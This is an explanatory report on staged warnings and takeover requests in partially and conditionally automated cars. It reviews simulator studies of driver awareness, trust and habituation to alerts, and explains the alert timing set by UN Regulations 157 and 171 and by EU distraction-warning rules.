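Drivers with the boxes reported better situation awareness than those with no display, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over. But none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The boxes' benefit for takeovers appeared only in a statistical model that linked the display to awareness and awareness to the takeover. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may have made them feel more aware.

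Both displays that included the planned path increased trust. This was a concern here because the car was failing, and in the test-track experiment only drivers with high trust crashed. The combined display raised trust most but gave drivers less awareness than the boxes alone. A designer who chose the display that drivers trusted most would therefore choose the wrong one for these failures.

The 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers also made their first manoeuvre later, and had less time left before a collision, when partial automation was steering than when they drove by hand.

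Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part. For staged warnings, this favours pre-alerts over monitoring requests wherever the system can predict with certainty that the driver will have to act. Where it can't, the monitoring request could include an explicit warning that the driver may have to brake without another alert. That might make drivers less likely to wait for one, but it would also make monitoring more demanding than a brief glance at the road, and researchers haven't tested this trade-off.

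Even if the takeover request never comes, the first warning is still worth giving, because a driver who has looked up has a chance to brake.

### Responses that fade

People also get used to alerts that are always correct. In *Investigating the Influence of Takeover Request Warning Methods on Driver Tension*, Fukuzawa, Watanuki and Kaede (2025) gave 12 men (average age 23) eight takeover requests in a simulator. The automated car drove in slow motorway traffic at 30 to 40 km/h while the men selected numbers in order on a handheld screen. After 2 to 5 minutes, the car requested a takeover with a sound, a message and a coloured light. The men then drove manually for 2 minutes before the next round.

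The researchers compared three series of alerts:

| Series | Alerts | Requests at which felt tension was significantly lower than at the first |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | All weak | Third to eighth |
| Combination | Different mixtures of strong and weak elements | Fifth, seventh and eighth |
| Switch | Strong at the third and sixth requests, otherwise weak | Fifth, seventh and eighth |

A weak alert combined a 400 Hz tone at 70 decibels with slowly flashing yellow text. A strong one combined a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 decibels with red text that flashed four times as fast. With only weak alerts, the men felt less tense from the third request onward. With the switch series, they reported feeling more tense when the strong alerts came, and their tension at those requests was not significantly below its starting level.

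Fukuzawa and colleagues conclude that an occasional stronger alert can briefly restore tension. The men's comments support this, but the statistical result is less convincing. Tension fell significantly at the same three requests in the combination series, which had a different pattern of alerts. With 12 people, the lack of a significant fall at the third and sixth requests could easily be due to chance.

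Skin conductance didn't change significantly over the eight requests in any series. The men's bodies may have kept reacting to the alert after it stopped making them feel tense, or the measurements may have reflected the work of taking over, which was the same each time.

It's also debatable whether a fall in tension is a problem. The researchers treat it as a sign that the warning is losing its effect, but the men took over successfully every time, and a designer of gentle alerts would want less tension. It would be a problem only if drivers also began to respond later or less carefully, and the experiment didn't compare how fast or how well they took over in earlier and later requests.

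Even so, the possibility that drivers will get used to alerts is a reason not to make all of them gentle. A soft chime may be pleasant at a planned exit, but a driver who has heard it many times when nothing was urgent may react slowly when it means that a crash is blocking the lane. The forceful signals that Kraut and colleagues tested produced faster reactions without a measurable rise in stress, so using one occasionally may do little harm. Making every request forceful wouldn't solve the problem, because drivers would probably get used to that too.

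Staged warnings can speed up or slow habituation. They add alerts, so drivers may get used to them sooner. But a stronger sound for the final request may keep its effect for longer if the frequent first alert is mild. This would work only if the strong sound stayed rare, so a takeover request at a planned exit should probably not use it.

Fukuzawa and colleagues issued eight requests within about an hour. In a real car, takeover requests might come days or weeks apart, which could let the response recover, but monitoring requests might come several times on every trip. The response to monitoring requests, the first stage, is therefore probably more likely to fade than the response to takeover requests.

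## What alerts do regulations and cars on sale use?

A Level 3 car approved under UN rules must intensify its takeover request within 4 seconds if the driver hasn't responded, and must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. The rules don't require a warning before the request. Level 2 cars in Europe must remind drivers who look away, and those reminders also intensify.

Drivers experience the later stages of an intensifying alert only if they haven't responded to the earlier ones, while an alert that prepares the driver reaches everyone before they have to act. Drivers take over about 3 seconds after a request on average, so many would respond before a Level 3 car had to intensify its request, and would experience only a single stage. Most experiments on staged warnings tested alerts that prepare the driver, so their results don't show that intensifying an alert lowers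 workload or stress.

### The Level 3 timeline

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's help. They may drive themselves only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A car approved under this regulation therefore couldn't drive itself towards a zebra crossing, unlike the cars in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

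The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out this sequence:

| Time after the request starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a warning the driver can feel, or both |
| 4 s at the latest | Intensifies the alert, which must now include a warning the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself, turns on the hazard lights and makes the signal more urgent |
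| About 17 s | Comes to a standstill, if it was travelling at 100 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² |

The last row is a calculation. The regulation sets a target of braking no harder than 4 m/s² in this manoeuvre, and a car that brakes more gently would take longer to stop. If the car or its automation has a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately.

The visual signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Sounds must be "loud and clear", but the rules for takeover requests don't specify a volume or limit how abruptly a sound may start. A manufacturer could therefore begin with a soft chime or a harsh alarm, as long as the alert becomes stronger by the fourth second. By contrast, if the indicator that shows the automation is on starts to flash, the regulation requires it to flash slowly so that it doesn't alarm the driver unnecessarily.

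The car must also stop showing films or games on its own displays as soon as the takeover request starts. This removes a reason to keep looking at the screen, but interrupts the driver partway through a film or game. A driver playing Tetris on a phone could keep playing, because the rule covers only displays built into the car.

To take over in response to a request, a driver must hold the wheel, and the car must confirm that they are paying attention, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also override the automation by steering, braking or accelerating firmly while holding the wheel. Once the driver has taken over, the car isn't allowed to switch automatically to Level 2 assistance, but it can correct the steering and gradually reduce that help. This might make the first seconds easier, since drivers in the study by Gruden and colleagues needed about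 8 seconds to steady their steering.

### How early the request must come

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The regulation doesn't turn this into a number of seconds, but the other limits imply one. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

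| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Distance needed to stop | Latest start of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 12.1 s before the exit |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 13.5 s before the exit |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 14.5 s before the exit |

The car may slow down during the 10 seconds, which would change these figures a little. Even so, a driver approaching an exit should get nearly twice the 7 seconds usually given in experiments. A fair test of staged warnings at exits would therefore compare them with a single request made about that early.

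For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation also requires the sensors to detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead in cars that drive themselves at up to 60 km/h, 90 metres at 100 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. At 100 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in 3.2 seconds, which is less than the time allowed before the request must intensify.

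The regulation therefore requires the car to keep driving during the request and to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If it can't avoid one by braking at less than 5 m/s², it must make an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the obstacle within its lane. Only cars that meet extra requirements may cross a lane marking to avoid the obstacle.

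In the example at the start, the driver playing Tetris was travelling at 100 km/h, 194 metres from an obstacle. A car that detected the obstacle at that distance could stop before reaching it by braking steadily at about 2 m/s². If it detected the obstacle at 90 metres and braked immediately, it would have to brake at about 4.3 m/s². An approved car that was working properly should therefore not hit the obstacle just because the driver kept playing.

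Many simulator experiments are harsher on drivers, because the car would have crashed if nobody had taken over. They are still relevant to failures and to drivers who don't trust the car to brake, but they probably overstate how often a driver in an approved car has to prevent a crash within seconds. The car's own braking could also frighten someone who is looking at a phone, and researchers who study only the sound of the alert would miss that.

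While bringing itself to a stop, the car may briefly brake harder than 4 m/s² to get the driver's attention. This jolt may be more startling than any sound tested so far, although it comes only after the driver has failed to respond for 10 seconds.

### Checking that the driver is available

A driver using Level 3 automation may look away from the road but must stay awake. Under Regulation No. 157, the car must check that the driver is available by looking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't react, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

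If a driver dozed off and the car used the full 30 seconds to detect this, the full 15 seconds for the warning and the minimum 10-second wait, it would start to stop 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of being awake. At 100 km/h, it would travel about 1.5 km in that time.

This warning comes before the takeover request, but it isn't a pre-alert, because a driver who reacts to it can go back to watching a film, and a driver who is awake and playing a game may never get the warning. The car must also make a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

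The regulation allows manufacturers to add a pre-alert, such as a message one minute before an exit, but doesn't require one. Two approved cars could therefore prepare their drivers very differently.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

These times still applied in December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a recent supplement to Regulation No. 157 in *UN R157* (2025). The supplement limits where cars may change lanes by themselves and clarifies the status of the system after the engine starts.

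In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of the two parallel texts is to become UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of this text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

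The new rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from systems that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. Regulation No. 157 already has similar requirements, so cars will probably continue to request a takeover, wait for a response and stop automatically if none comes. Cars that never need a driver would avoid stressful takeover requests.

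### Reminders in Level 2 cars

Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road all the time, so their cars have to detect when they don't. The European rules for this, UN Regulation No. 171 (original text on EUR-Lex), describe three kinds of alert. A hands-on request means the driver should hold the wheel, and an eyes-on request means they should look at the road. A direct control alert means they must take over steering, or both steering and speed, immediately and without assistance.

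Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, compared these rules with two others. One was the older UN Regulation No. 79, which covered systems then on sale, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist. The other was the EU's rules on distraction warnings, which also apply when no assistance is switched on. All the times below are the latest allowed, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel:

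| Rule and behaviour | First alert | Intensified alert | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 171, eyes off the road | 5 s | 8 s | Direct control alert at 13 s; car starts to stop at 18 s |
| No. 171, hands off the wheel | 5 s | 15 s | Car starts to stop at 25 s |
| No. 79, hands off the wheel | 15 s | 30 s | Assistance switches off at 60 s |
| EU distraction rules, looking down at 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s | Optional | Nothing further required |
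| EU distraction rules, looking down at 20 to 50 km/h | 6 s | Optional | Nothing further required |

The later times for Regulation No. 171 are sums of its separate limits. The regulation allows a car to delay the first hands-on request by up to 5 seconds if the driver is watching the road, which would delay the later steps too. Manufacturers can also warn sooner, skip stages or give several alerts together.

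At 120 km/h, a driver who looks down at a phone could travel 167 metres before the first eyes-on request and 600 metres before the car began to stop. Mütze calculates that under the older rules, a car could travel 2 km at that speed with nobody holding the wheel. Those rules required the car to check only the driver's hands, and in some cars a weight on the steering wheel could defeat that check.

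The first hands-on request can be silent, but an eyes-on request needs a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal, unless the car can confirm the driver has seen the visual one. The intensified alert must always include something the driver can hear or feel.

The direct control alert resembles a sudden takeover request more closely than the other reminders do. It may require someone who has looked away for 13 seconds to start driving without help. The alert shouldn't surprise the driver after two earlier ones, but someone who ignored both may know very little about the traffic. Intensifying an alert makes a response more likely but doesn't give the driver more time to understand the road.

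### How far the rules prepare a Level 2 driver

Regulation No. 171 also requires a preparing alert. When the car detects that it is approaching a limit of its assistance, it must tell the driver "with appropriate lead time". The regulation doesn't set a number of seconds, so manufacturers must justify their own timing to the approval authority. The experiments on gaps between warnings offer little guidance on this timing, because they mostly tested drivers who were playing games while using Level 3 automation.

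Recent rule changes make this early notice more important. Amendments that took effect on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) let cars start some manoeuvres by themselves and omit hands-on requests in some situations (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). Drivers whose hands are in their lap have to reach further for the wheel when the assistance ends.

Under a 2026 proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel would have to request that they put their hands back on it at least 7 seconds before a motorway-like road ends. At 130 km/h, that is about 250 metres. This would be a preparing alert, because every driver would get it with time left to prepare. In the Level 3 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers put a hand on the wheel an average of 3 to 5 seconds after the first message, so 7 seconds should be enough for that. A driver who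 has stopped following the traffic may need longer.

*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, calls the coming generation of hands-off systems risky. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's representative raised a similar concern when a UN working party discussed the next amendments in January 2026, saying that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. Drivers who can't tell the two apart might expect a takeover request that a Level 2 car isn't designed to give.

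### Distraction warnings without assistance

In the EU, cars also need distraction warnings for ordinary driving. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website on European law, this applies to all new vehicles from 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set the technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that the UN forum adopted a regulation based on these requirements in March 2026.

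The car must warn the driver with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. Most of the sound must be between 50 and 90 decibels, a range that includes the weak and strong tones that Fukuzawa and colleagues tested. Sounds in this range are quieter than those typically used to trigger startle, so these warnings are more likely to surprise or annoy drivers than to startle them.

The rules cover only looking down, roughly towards the lap, the footwell or the lower part of the dashboard. Mütze objects that many drivers hold or mount their phones higher up, where the car doesn't have to detect that they are looking at them. Regulation No. 171 is stricter about where drivers look, because looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road.

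A car may suspend the distraction warning while a Level 2 system with its own driver monitoring is active. Above 50 km/h, a driver using such a system may therefore be able to look at their lap for 5 seconds instead of 3.5 before the car reacts. This is odd because drivers with assistance may be more tempted to look away.

Drivers can switch the distraction warning off, but it turns back on each time they start the car. The reminders in Regulation No. 171 are harder to avoid. A driver who finds them annoying can watch the road or stop using the assistance. If a car has to stop itself more than once because the driver isn't responding, it must block the assistance for the rest of the trip.

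### Five seconds or two?

Mütze argues that the 5-second limit in Regulation No. 171 is too long. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving, in which looking away for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He would prefer a limit of 2 seconds, or at most the 3.5 seconds in the EU's distraction rules. He also objects that the EU lets drivers look away for longer at low speeds, where they are more likely to meet cyclists and children.

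His argument about low speeds is convincing. At 49 km/h, a driver can look down for 6 seconds and travel about 82 metres, while at 50 km/h the limit drops to 3.5 seconds, or about 49 metres. The case for a general limit of 2 seconds is less certain. The 2006 study compared glances with normal driving, but a Level 2 car keeps steering while the driver looks away. However, a driver who relies on the assistance may take longer to notice when it fails.

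A 2-second limit would also produce many more alerts, including for drivers who were about to look up anyway. Drivers could habituate faster to more frequent alerts, and some might switch the warning off. Weighing these drawbacks against the benefit of shorter glances requires comparing different limits in the same cars.

Regulation No. 171 also lets a car count a driver as attentive again after they have looked at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds, if the manufacturer considers that long enough for the situation. A driver can't learn much about the traffic in that time. Manufacturers must have a way to deal with repeated short glances away, but may choose the method. Reminders also can't detect whether a driver is thinking about the road, and some drivers in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues hit an object they were looking at.

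### Ratings in the United States

The UN rules on assisted driving don't apply in the United States. There, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems, including how they monitor drivers and how their reminders intensify. Of the first 14 systems it rated, in March 2024, 11 received the lowest of four grades and none received the highest. The ratings put public pressure on manufacturers, but they can still sell cars with poor ratings.

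### What is known from real roads

Research on everyday driving gives good reason to remind Level 2 drivers to pay attention. Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers who were used to driver assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as when driving manually. In another 2021 study, by Reagan and colleagues, the longer drivers had used the system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

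Drivers may also switch on assistance when the road is quiet, and they might look at a phone more at such times even without assistance. That could explain part of the difference Dunn and colleagues found, but it explains less well why drivers became more disengaged over time.

These findings are about distraction and don't show how drivers respond to a reminder, whether it adds to their workload, or how stressful they find it. A beep reminding drivers to look up probably demands less of them than a takeover request, but they may hear it many times a day, and an irritating sound could matter more on a long commute than during an hour in a simulator.

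Regulators also want more evidence. At the January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules for Level 2 cars before extending them again. The head of the group drafting the amendments replied that each round added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The meeting's chair invited all countries to send safety data. The proposed amendments would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events.

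Level 3 cars collect some of the information researchers need. Regulation No. 157 requires each car to record when it makes a takeover request and why, when the driver takes over, and when the car begins to stop by itself. With enough of these records, researchers could find out how often drivers respond before the request intensifies, and whether they respond more slowly after months of use.

The records would be less useful for comparing alerts that differ only slightly, because the times are given in whole seconds and may be off by a second. In the zebra crossing experiment, for example, the monitoring request made drivers brake only 0.44 seconds sooner. The required records also don't include the driver's heart rate, workload or annoyance. To study stress on real roads, researchers would have to recruit drivers who agreed to wear sensors or answer questions after each alert, and match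 this data to the car's records.
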